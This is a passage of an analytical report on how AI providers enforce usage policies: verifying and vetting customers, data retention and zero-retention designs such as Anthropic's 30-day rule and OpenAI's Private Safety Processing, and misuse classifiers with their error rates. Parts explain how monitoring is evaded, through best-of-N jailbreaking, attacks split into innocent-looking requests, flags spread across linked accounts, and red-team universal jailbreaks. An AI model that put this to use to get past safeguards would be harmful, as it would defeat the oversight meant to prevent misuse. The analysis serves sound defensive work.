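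The price might still be reasonable for catching a violator who writes malware, but hardly for catching one who forgot to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. Verifying only the customers who ask for something risky costs less. If 1,000 of the 10,000 customers wanted the most capable model, checking them would cost $20,000. OpenAI's document check works this way, applying only to certain models.

Displacement could be worse for AI providers than it was for Meta. Meta could have verified everyone on its own platforms, but an AI provider can't verify its rivals' customers. A deployer that refuses Anthropic's checks can try a competitor, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. It would have to rebuild its product around the new model, but PIRG's teddy bears suggest that this takes very little work for a simple chatbot.

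### Reviewing the planned product

Verification establishes who a customer is, but many duties in a usage policy concern the customer's product. OpenAI used to check the product too. When it opened its API to a limited group of developers in 2020, it required a review before any application went live. Its reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

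A review like this can stop a forbidden product before it has any customers, and it can make an honest developer add a missing safeguard. It is also the first of these checks to address end users, because a reviewer can require user accounts or limits on what users may type. But an honest developer faces delay and uncertainty, and may spend months on a product before learning that the provider won't allow it.

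OpenAI had switched to monitoring by November 2022, probably in large part because of growth. In March 2021 it counted about 300 applications built on its GPT-3 model, few enough for a small team to read about each one. By November 2023 it had two million developers.

Reviewers also had trouble predicting what would go wrong. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, OpenAI wrote that the misuse it found often differed from what it had feared most. It had worried about political disinformation, but the cases it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Monitoring can detect misuse that a reviewer, working from a description of the product, did not think to ask about.

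Review is possible even at high volume. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 app submissions in 2025, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple can afford this partly because it takes a commission on many of the resulting sales.

Most of those rejections had little to do with dangerous products. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, in 1,354,418 rejections, and its safety rules in only 151,159. Some rejections involved more than one set of rules. The 23% therefore suggests how much ordinary carelessness a reviewer can catch, but it is a poor estimate of how many developers intend harm.

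Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, equal to about 18% of all rejections. The share of rejected apps that were eventually approved is probably higher, because an app that is rejected three times and then approved adds three rejections but only one approval. Some of these developers may have persuaded Apple that the rejection was wrong, but many presumably fixed the problem. An AI provider would likewise want an honest deployer with weak safeguards to improve them and then gain access.

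Apple can inspect an app before approving it because developers submit the finished product, whereas an AI provider receives only API requests. When a developer first asks for an API key, there may be no product to inspect, since the developer needs the key to build it. One key can later serve several products, and some of them, such as an internal tool for ranking job applicants, will never be open to the public.

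The product can also change at any time. A homework company can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon so that a tutor that refused to write essays starts writing them. Apple reviews new versions of apps, and it rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Even so, it removed nearly 59,000 apps that year because their developers had altered them after approval to commit financial fraud. Some had started as a simple puzzle or calculator. A deployer doesn't need to submit anything when it changes a prompt, so a provider's approval would go out of date much faster than Apple's.

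A refusal from Apple also does more damage to a business than one from an AI provider. Apple's store is the main way to reach iPhone users in most of the world, so a developer has a strong reason to fix whatever the reviewer disliked. A deployer refused by one AI provider can still choose another model.

Providers could still do a limited form of product review. They could ask for a demonstration login, as Apple does for apps that require an account, and Google's terms already allow Google to access and use a deployer's product. Such reviews would be practical for a few sensitive categories, such as products for children. Apple applies stricter rules to apps in its Kids category, and kept more than 5,000 apps out of it in 2025.

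A retailer has begun this kind of review for AI toys. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, Giella (2026) reported on December 3 that Amazon had removed a number of children's chatbot toys, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. In November, more than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to remove such toys. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay welcomed the removals but said that they had missed a few toys and that it was unclear how approval would work.

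A retailer can test the bear by talking to it, which an AI provider can't do. But most AI toys send a child's words over the internet to an AI company's model and play back the answer, so the manufacturer can change the model or the prompt after Amazon has approved the toy, much as the calculator developers changed their apps.

### Admitting only vetted customers

Providers block a few capabilities by default and open them only to customers they approve. Computer security is the main case, because a request that helps a bank find a flaw in its own software can also help a thief find it. The text of the request may not reveal which of them sent it, so the provider tries to establish who the customer is before granting access.

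In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from public release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to partners that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They qualified because of the systems they look after, and Anthropic gave them the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software for weaknesses.

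That month Anthropic also opened a Cyber Verification Program for users of its publicly available models. Security professionals can apply if their work includes vulnerability research or penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Approval lets them do legitimate work that Anthropic's safeguards might otherwise block.

OpenAI designed its Trusted Access for Cyber program to admit many more people. Under the rules it announced in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, and a company could request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed more permissive models had to apply separately. In April OpenAI began offering the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can help them analyse a program without its source code. Members still had to follow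 the usage policy, which forbids activities such as attacking systems without permission.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for biology in April 2026, when it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to qualified business customers in the United States. It reviewed the benefit of the proposed research, the applicant's safety oversight, and whether the applicant could control which of its staff used the model. The last criterion goes further than an identity check, because without such control, unauthorized people could use an approved laboratory's account.

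This kind of vetting works well against impostors and against criminals who could not explain why they need the capability. It suits a small group of applicants who have employers and professional reputations and are glad to identify themselves. It is hardest on applicants without that backing. A self-taught researcher who finds flaws in their spare time may be honest and skilled but have little to show a reviewer. The essay seller and the careless toymaker are never vetted, because ordinary models already do everything they need.

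Approving a company doesn't rule out misuse either, since an employee can misuse the company's access or a thief can steal its key. OpenAI therefore wanted to see what its vetted customers were doing. It warned that it might limit the more permissive models for customers with zero data retention, and for those using them through another company's platform, where OpenAI would know less about who was using the models and why.

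## What providers can see of deployers' traffic

After a deployer gets its API key, the provider learns about it mostly from the requests it sends. The provider may still learn little, because each request contains only part of the product, a cloud host may handle the request instead, and under some agreements nobody keeps it afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed these arrangements in 2026. They wanted to look for misuse spread across many requests, while banks and other regulated customers did not want to leave their data with an AI company.

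### One request from the homework app

When a pupil photographs an equation, the app sends the picture to the homework company's server. The server adds the system prompt and the earlier messages, attaches the API key and forwards everything to the provider. The key identifies the account that made the request and will be billed for it. The provider also receives the time of the request and the network address it came from. That address normally belongs to the company's server, not the pupil's phone, so the provider can't use it to locate the pupil. The provider then processes the system prompt, the picture and the conversation to generate the answer.

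The system prompt can be the most revealing part of a deployer's traffic. An instruction to write like a sixteen-year-old and avoid phrases that teachers' detection software flags would expose a seller of forbidden essays faster than the essays would. But deployers don't have to explain their business in the prompt, and a careful seller would just ask for essays in a plain style.

Deployers that build agents send the provider more data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by using other software, and it needs the result of each step before it can take the next. The deployer therefore sends back files, search results and error messages. A provider that serves a bank's coding agent may receive much of the bank's source code, which helps explain why banks care so much about who stores their requests.

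The provider cannot see the app's screen, its advertising or how the pupil uses the answer. The homework company may also rewrite an answer before showing it. The provider may not see all of the product's AI use either, because the company can send tutoring requests to Claude and essay-writing requests to an open-weight model on its own servers.

Providers keep some records even when they don't store conversations. OpenAI treats account details, billing information, usage statistics and support requests as "system data", separate from customer content. Such records can support an investigation by themselves. In 2025, Microsoft relied on its own business records, not customer content, when it examined an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

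### Telling end users apart

OpenAI's safety identifier, the optional code for each end user, can also help the provider notice misuse. If one of the homework company's 50,000 pupils keeps asking how to make a toxin, the provider can use the code to group that pupil's requests, see the pattern and block only that pupil. Without the code, those requests are mixed with every other pupil's under a single API key.

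Hashing the same email address always produces the same code, so the provider can recognise the pupil when she returns without receiving her address. This only partly protects her privacy, since anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into the address before hashing prevents such matching. But if two deployers use different secrets, the pupil will have a different code in each app, and a provider that blocks her in one won't recognise her in the other.

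Hashed user identifiers help most when an honest deployer has some dishonest users, because the provider relies on the deployer to supply the identifiers. A homework app that lets pupils start without registering has nothing stable to hash. A deployer selling essays that the provider forbids could attach a new identifier to every request, making a few heavy users look like thousands of occasional ones. The provider might notice that no identifier recurs, which would be odd for a tutoring app, but it could not work out who the real users were.

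### What providers lose when nobody keeps the requests

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, answers, and information derived from them, such as classifier results. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content left out of the logs through either zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring, a looser setting that still lets them use features that store data.

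Some features, such as saved conversations, can store content even for a customer with ZDR. OpenAI also keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States generally need approval for one of the restricted logging arrangements, so a Canadian deployer would leave OpenAI fewer records to examine even if it only wanted its data kept in Canada.

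Even under ZDR, OpenAI's automated safety checks can evaluate each request, including the earlier messages in it, while its systems process it. Because the content isn't stored, OpenAI can't compare a conversation with earlier conversations or with those from other accounts, and no person can read it later. ZDR therefore lowers the inspectable share of violating use (c in the enforcement formula) mainly for misuse that no single request reveals.

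Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking for such misuse, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Suppose each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if the provider judges each request in isolation, the attacker can make 500 attempts and has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500).

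A provider might catch this attack without storing any prompts by counting how many of the account's requests its filters have blocked. Stored content matters more when every request looks innocent, because the filters would block none of them and the count would stay at zero. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes conversations that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. An attacker might ask in one conversation how a brand of remote-login software stores passwords, and in another how to copy large files off a server quietly.

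### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic designated both as covered models, its term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that prompts and outputs would be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, so that automated systems could look for patterns across requests.

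The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention (ZDR), either with Anthropic directly or through a cloud host. A startup on Anthropic's ordinary terms had nothing to change. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

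By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. Eligible customers can still use older Claude models with zero data retention (ZDR). The rule therefore addresses dangerous capabilities more than it enforces the usage policy in general, since older models can also be misused, for example to write students' school essays.

Many regulated customers found the rule hard to accept, even those who understood its purpose. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts. Rules also limit who may see some of the data, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. These customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, trained and cleared for the work.

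Securosis, a security research firm, objected in June to how the rule was introduced on Amazon's cloud. It said customers had chosen Amazon so that the model's maker would not see their data, and then learned about the change on the day of the launch. A single setting could allow retention across a whole account, and anyone with a suitable key could change it before the security team knew it existed. Securosis also warned that American law could force a US company to hand over European customers' data.

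### What changed on Amazon Bedrock

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, resells other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* in April 2026, model makers such as Anthropic delivered their models to AWS, which ran copies in accounts the makers could not enter. The makers therefore had no access to prompts, answers or logs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated at the time that Bedrock's abuse checks were fully automated and that Bedrock did not store content. AWS might share anonymised classifier results with model makers. From these, Anthropic could learn that a kind of misuse was becoming more common, but not which deployer was responsible.

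Fable 5 appeared to end this separation. AWS's launch post told customers that to use the model they had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share", and warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." Press coverage such as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described the arrangement the same way. A mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that Bedrock would share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days.

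Anthropic said that retained data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis pointed out that both companies could be right if the data sat on Amazon's machines while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. A customer's lawyers cared at least as much about who could read the data as about where it was.

By October AWS had rewritten the documentation and introduced a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS keeps the content and its own staff carry out any human review that the model's maker requires. The old setting remains so customers don't have to reconfigure their accounts, but AWS describes it as a legacy option that shares nothing. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* applies the same arrangement to Fable 5.2.

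The 30-day requirement therefore remained, but the reviewer changed from Anthropic to AWS at some point between mid-June and October. The documentation gives no reason for the change. AWS wrote that it does not support sharing content with model makers "today", which leaves open whether Anthropic received any during the summer.

As a result, Bedrock customers gained privacy, while Anthropic became more dependent on AWS to enforce Anthropic's rules. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the account holder with questions, and it can suspend an account that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. An attacker who split a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would leave part of the evidence with each company, and each part might not look suspicious on its own.

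### Who holds and reads the data on each channel

The table is based on the companies' documentation from autumn 2026. The Bedrock rows also use a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The rows for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for reselling models, rely on Anthropic's description. The rows for covered models show the default arrangement, but some large customers have exceptions.

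| Channel | Who stores content | For how long | Who may read it | What reaches the model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems and reviewers | Full requests and answers |
| OpenAI's API with ZDR | Nobody, apart from some flagged images | Not kept after processing | Automated checks during processing | Full content while processing, then safety signals |
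| Anthropic's API, covered models | Anthropic | 30 days, longer if flagged | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in limited cases | Full requests and answers |
| Amazon Bedrock, covered Claude models | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS's systems and reviewers | No content |
| Amazon Bedrock, older Claude models | Nobody | Not kept | Automated checks during processing | No content |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | AWS, for flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No content |
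| Google Cloud, covered Claude models | Data stays in Google's cloud | 30 days, longer if flagged | Approved reviewers in limited cases, employer not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft Foundry, covered Claude models | Not specified | 30 days, longer if flagged | Approved reviewers in limited cases, employer not specified | Not specified |

The Bedrock rows don't show a small inconsistency in AWS's documents about human review of Fable traffic. AWS's description of abuse detection limits review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its description of retention allows review of any request.

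The gaps for Google Cloud and Foundry matter more. Anthropic said that retained data stays in the host's cloud, using almost the same words for Google as for Amazon. But AWS was telling its customers at the time that Anthropic would receive their data, so knowing where the data is stored isn't enough to tell who can read it. For Foundry, Anthropic explains how to turn retention on but not where the data goes.

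Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, though Amazon bills for it, and handles retained data there just as it does for direct customers. If a deployer moved from there to Bedrock, Anthropic would no longer see its traffic, even if the deployer kept the same model and product.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent models had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly made the comparison with Anthropic, which OpenAI had not named.

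Suppose a bank uses the system, called Private Safety Processing, for its coding agent. OpenAI's model answers each request as usual, and the content goes into storage the bank controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would keep the content on its own machines, encrypted with keys the bank controls. Automated software examines related requests together. If it finds something worrying, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, for example that it concerns a serious cyberattack.

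OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the bank's account, but its staff can't open the conversation to see whether the software made a mistake. The bank can check its own records, and if it wants to appeal or explain what its engineers were doing, it can send OpenAI the relevant content.

This makes it harder to correct false alarms. Under the default arrangement, an OpenAI reviewer could read a flagged exchange and find that it was a routine security test. Under the new one, somebody at the bank has to find the exchange and get permission to share it. A law firm may not have the right to share it at all, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, listed appeals among the unsolved challenges of such designs.

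OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI now offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing to customers who set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI also refers customers to an appendix of the white paper, which implies that the paper has appeared in some form. The documentation doesn't give the number of customers using the system.

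In the documentation, OpenAI also reserves powers that the August preview did not describe. It can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after giving written notice. Under one version of this restriction, Private Retention, OpenAI encrypts the customer's stored content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the stricter version, Safety Retention, it can keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI reserves this for when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

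### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 after consulting more than 100 customers. They included eight members of a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, who spent months on the questions of who would hold the data and the keys and when a person could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

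Anthropic's first steps are similar to OpenAI's. The bank can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and pays its cloud host for the storage. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials.

The two designs differ in what happens after the software finds something. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and may use them to sanction the customer. Anthropic said its flags would go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", and that its own employees would not need to review them. It did not say whether it would also receive a signal, or whether the customer would have to report its findings.

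The rollout has been slower than OpenAI's. In September Anthropic hoped to make the system broadly available later in the fall. In its November list of covered models, Anthropic still said the rollout would happen in phases, and AWS described customer-held keys and storage on Bedrock as planned. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with ZDR. On Bedrock they can do so only until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will retain all of their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. If customer-held storage isn't ready by then, the banks will be in the same position as in June, except that Amazon will be the reviewer.

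The interim concession covers only customers' own internal business applications, although Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer it to their eligible business customers. A bank could use it for a coding agent that only its engineers use, but the homework company could not use it for an app with anonymous pupils. This limit is sensible because a bank knows its employees and can discipline them, whereas a company that runs a consumer app may know almost nothing about its users.

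### What it means for the customer to hold the keys

Any software that detects misuse has to read the content somewhere, whoever owns the storage. OpenAI's existing key-management feature for business customers requires that its systems be able to request decryption from the customer's key service. Private Safety Processing may work differently. But if the new systems resemble that feature, a customer who holds the keys could record each use of them and withdraw permission, while the provider's software could still read the text when permitted.

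Tetali pointed to technologies that could give stronger assurance. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation lets a customer verify which software is running there. With these, a bank could confirm that the detection software sends out only an alert category. But every software update would need to be verified again, and Tetali also listed updates among the difficulties.

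The provider also has to trust the customer, because the customer now holds the evidence the provider needs to monitor it. A dishonest customer could delete its logs or cut off access to the keys before the software compared one week's requests with the next. The provider could refuse to serve any account whose storage it can't read. It could also keep a hash of each record, which would reveal later changes without revealing the text. Neither company mentioned such measures in its announcement.

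### How the designs handle the four kinds of violator

Both systems would help an honest deployer with weak safeguards, provided they are designed to detect the fault. If a bank's agent starts probing computers that the bank doesn't own, the bank's security team will want to know and can find the cause faster than Anthropic or OpenAI could. But Anthropic designed its system to detect serious misuse, and an AI tutor that gives a fourteen-year-old bad advice about dieting probably wouldn't trigger it. Neither system can detect that an app's screen is missing an AI disclosure.

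When an end user misbehaves, the deployer is usually the best party to alert. It can match the alert to an account and suspend that one person, whereas the provider has at most a hashed identifier for the user. A large company has staff to do this at any hour. A five-person startup might leave the alert unread for a week, but it is also less likely to have zero data retention, so the provider may hold the logs itself.

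Customer review works well against a thief who uses a stolen API key. Anthropic looks for signs of such theft, and the flag goes to the victim, who has good reason to replace the key. Review could fail if the thief had also broken into the victim's cloud account, where the logs are. A fake company, however, would receive the alerts about its own conduct. Approval for ZDR or one of the new systems would be its best protection from scrutiny, so the providers have to check applicants for these privileges more carefully than they check ordinary customers.

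The designs differ most when the customer itself is the violator. If a security firm passed every check and then used the model to break into its clients' competitors, Anthropic's design would send the flag to people who already know about the break-ins and want them to continue. Anthropic's announcement covers outside attackers, stolen credentials and misbehaving agents, but not a customer that ignores the flags it receives.

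Under the interim ZDR arrangement, Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. A real-time classifier might block the security firm's most blatant requests. If an attack were divided into innocent-looking pieces, however, Anthropic would have to learn of the misuse before it could withdraw the arrangement, and the system meant to find such attacks sends its reports to the firm.

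OpenAI's design handles this case better, because the firm can't prevent the alert from reaching OpenAI. The firm can still claim that it was doing authorised testing and decline to share the conversations, or share only those that support its claim. OpenAI would then have to decide based on a category, a severity and the account's history. It could impose Safety Retention to collect better evidence, but it has to notify the firm in writing first, and the firm could then follow the rules or move the rest of the work to another provider.

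A seller of forbidden essays is unlikely to encounter any of this. It would probably use an ordinary account, where OpenAI by default keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and can read them. Lack of access to the seller's traffic would therefore not explain a failure to notice it.

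## How misuse is detected and how often detection errs

Even when a provider can read a deployer's traffic, it has to find a few violations among millions of ordinary requests. Software does nearly all of this work, and people review a small share of what it flags. Some checks run before or while the model answers, and others run later on everything an account has sent. A harmful product is hard to catch with any of these checks if the harm doesn't show in the text.

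### Matching known images

The most reliable check detects only copies of known child sexual abuse images. A program converts each uploaded image into a short code called a hash and looks for that code in a database made from known abuse material. Many systems use hashes that barely change when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A match is seldom wrong, because people have already examined the original.

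In April 2026, AWS's documentation stated that Bedrock would block a request containing an apparent image of child sexual abuse and return an error to the deployer. The documentation said AWS might also report the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026. Hash matches led to 12,614 of them, or 84%. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has hashed yet, and 193 concerned other conduct, such as grooming or trafficking. Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.

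The counts don't show how much material Anthropic missed. A new image, including one made with AI, isn't in the database until someone finds it, so the large share of matches may only mean that known images are easier to catch. The figures cover Anthropic's first-party services, and Anthropic doesn't say how many reports, if any, involved a deployer's product.

### Blocking or rerouting a request

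Providers use classifiers to detect misuse that hash matching can't recognise, such as a request for help with a weapon, which may be worded in a way nobody has used before. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Several can run during one conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. Providers choose how high a classifier's score must be before they act. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate work.

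*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system against chemical weapons. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, allowing explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of both and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway.

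Checking the prompt and the answer separately can miss misuse, because an answer may look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by scoring the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It also greatly reduced the compute needed by splitting the system into two stages. The first stage is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced the numbers. This stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier built from a small Claude model. Because a false alarm at the first stage led only to a second check, the researchers could set that stage's threshold low.

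Providers do not have to refuse a flagged request. When a request to Claude Fable 5 sets off the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A mistaken flag then harms the user less than a suspension would, but a wrongly flagged toxicologist, for example, may never learn why the model's answers are more cautious.

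Classifiers supplement the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, and that training involves the same trade-off between stopping misuse and allowing harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests of biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous ones, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it refused only 1.1% of harmless ones, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5.

A classifier adds less protection when it misses the same requests that the model wrongly answers. If a model wrongly answers 6% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 10%, only 0.6% get through when their failures are independent. As many as 6% could get through if the same wording gets past both. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail together.

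### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 break its rules, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The classifier flags 95 of the violations and about 5,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 violations, its precision would still be just under 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to 16%, because the classifier would then flag only about 500 legitimate requests.

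A single flag is weak evidence of misuse. Blocking a request because of one may still be reasonable, since a legitimate user loses one answer and can rephrase the question, but suspending an account because of one would mostly punish legitimate customers.

### Combining evidence about an account

Providers can detect misuse much more precisely by counting flags per account instead of judging each request separately. Suppose the 1,000,000 requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of those accounts send ten violations each. A legitimate account gets half a false flag on average, while a violator gets about ten flags. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags, it will catch practically all ten violators and, on average, fewer than two legitimate accounts, which raises precision from under 2% to about 86%.

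That calculation wrongly assumes that false flags fall at random. A security firm may spend all day sending harmless requests that resemble attacks. If 20 of the legitimate accounts belonged to such firms, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of their requests, nearly all 20 would reach the threshold. Precision would drop to about a third, and most of the accounts under investigation would belong to these firms.

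One user's misuse is hard to detect when a large business sends all its users' requests through a single account. If a homework company sends 1,000,000 legitimate requests and 0.5% are wrongly flagged, the account will collect about 5,000 false flags, and chance alone will typically move that total up or down by about 70. One pupil who sends ten dangerous requests won't noticeably change it. But if the company has 50,000 pupils and labels each request with an identifier for the pupil who sent it, her flags will stand out, since about 90% of the others will have none.

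Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still count flags, but it can't review the five flagged requests to see whether a security firm or a criminal sent them. It also can't search unflagged requests for misuse that is visible only across many requests, such as the state-sponsored espionage and data extortion that Anthropic gives as examples.

Storing traffic can also reduce false positives, which affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Forrester listed this as one purpose of Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models, presumably because engineers can look up which harmless requests repeatedly trigger the safeguards.

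### Linking accounts and asking a person

A violator can stay below a threshold of five flags by spreading the flags across several accounts. Providers can look for signs that accounts belong together, such as a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts. This is most useful against organised efforts, such as the campaigns to copy Claude's abilities using large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

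A careful group can avoid having its accounts linked by varying its payment cards and prompts. Honest, unrelated businesses can also look connected, since a software agency may build apps for a dozen clients from one template. Many unrelated deployers rent servers from the same cloud host, so shared network addresses are weaker evidence of a connection between API customers than between people using a chatbot at home.

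A person often has to settle the doubtful cases. One reviewer spending five minutes on each of the roughly 5,100 flags in the first example would need about 425 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Reviewing the dozen accounts that reached the threshold, at an hour each, would take a day and a half. Account-level analysis therefore makes careful human review practical as well as improving precision.

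Human reviewers can recognise when a classifier has wrongly flagged a routine security test or a novelist's plot. But like the classifier, they see only the transcript and not the rest of the product.

### Error rates that providers have published

Providers have published some error rates, but they come from very different tests. Several tests involved red-teamers, people a company asks or pays to attack its safeguards. Red-teamers often use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those safeguards. The table also includes figures that VentureBeat reported for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users.

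| System | What the company measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers | Jailbreak attempts refused, using attempts kept out of training | Over 95%, against 14% without classifiers | Sharma and colleagues |
| The same classifiers | Increase in refusals on Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points | Sharma and colleagues |
| Anthropic's two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Share of real traffic flagged in December 2025 | 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |
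| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Recall for biology-related content | 96% | VentureBeat |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | Recall for content about weaponization | 84% | VentureBeat |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safeguards | Recall on red-teamers' key prompts about novel biological threats | 93.5% | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Share of sessions in which a request went to the older model | Under 5% | Forrester |

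The recall figures measure performance on test material, and real violators may behave differently. To get its 93.5% figure, OpenAI asked red-teamers to attempt six tasks it had devised as stand-ins for threats more serious than it believes GPT-5.6 can enable. It described the result as early and planned to add more scenarios. Different testers might have found prompts that the safeguards handle worse.

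The two ChatGPT agent figures probably have to be multiplied. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's design as a fast topic filter that calls, only when necessary, on a classifier that uses more compute. If the reasoning monitor examines only what the topic classifier passes on, and each has the recall in the table, together they catch about 81% of weaponization content (0.96 × 0.84).

Detection misses nearly one dangerous exchange in five, but OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips through. It expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated help tailored to their problems, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them down. If each request is detected independently with 81% recall, the chance that five requests all escape detection is less than 1 in 3,000.

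A jailbreak that works once will often work again. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody extracted answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype that withstood those attacks refused far more requests than the later version, a difference the table doesn't show. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 points, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead. The 2025 results therefore don't establish that a single system could both withstand determined human attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users' requests.

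The 2026 results are better evidence because Cunningham and colleagues tested the same system against attackers and on real traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, and found one attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests while running in the background without affecting users' answers. However, experts outside the main red-teaming program had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

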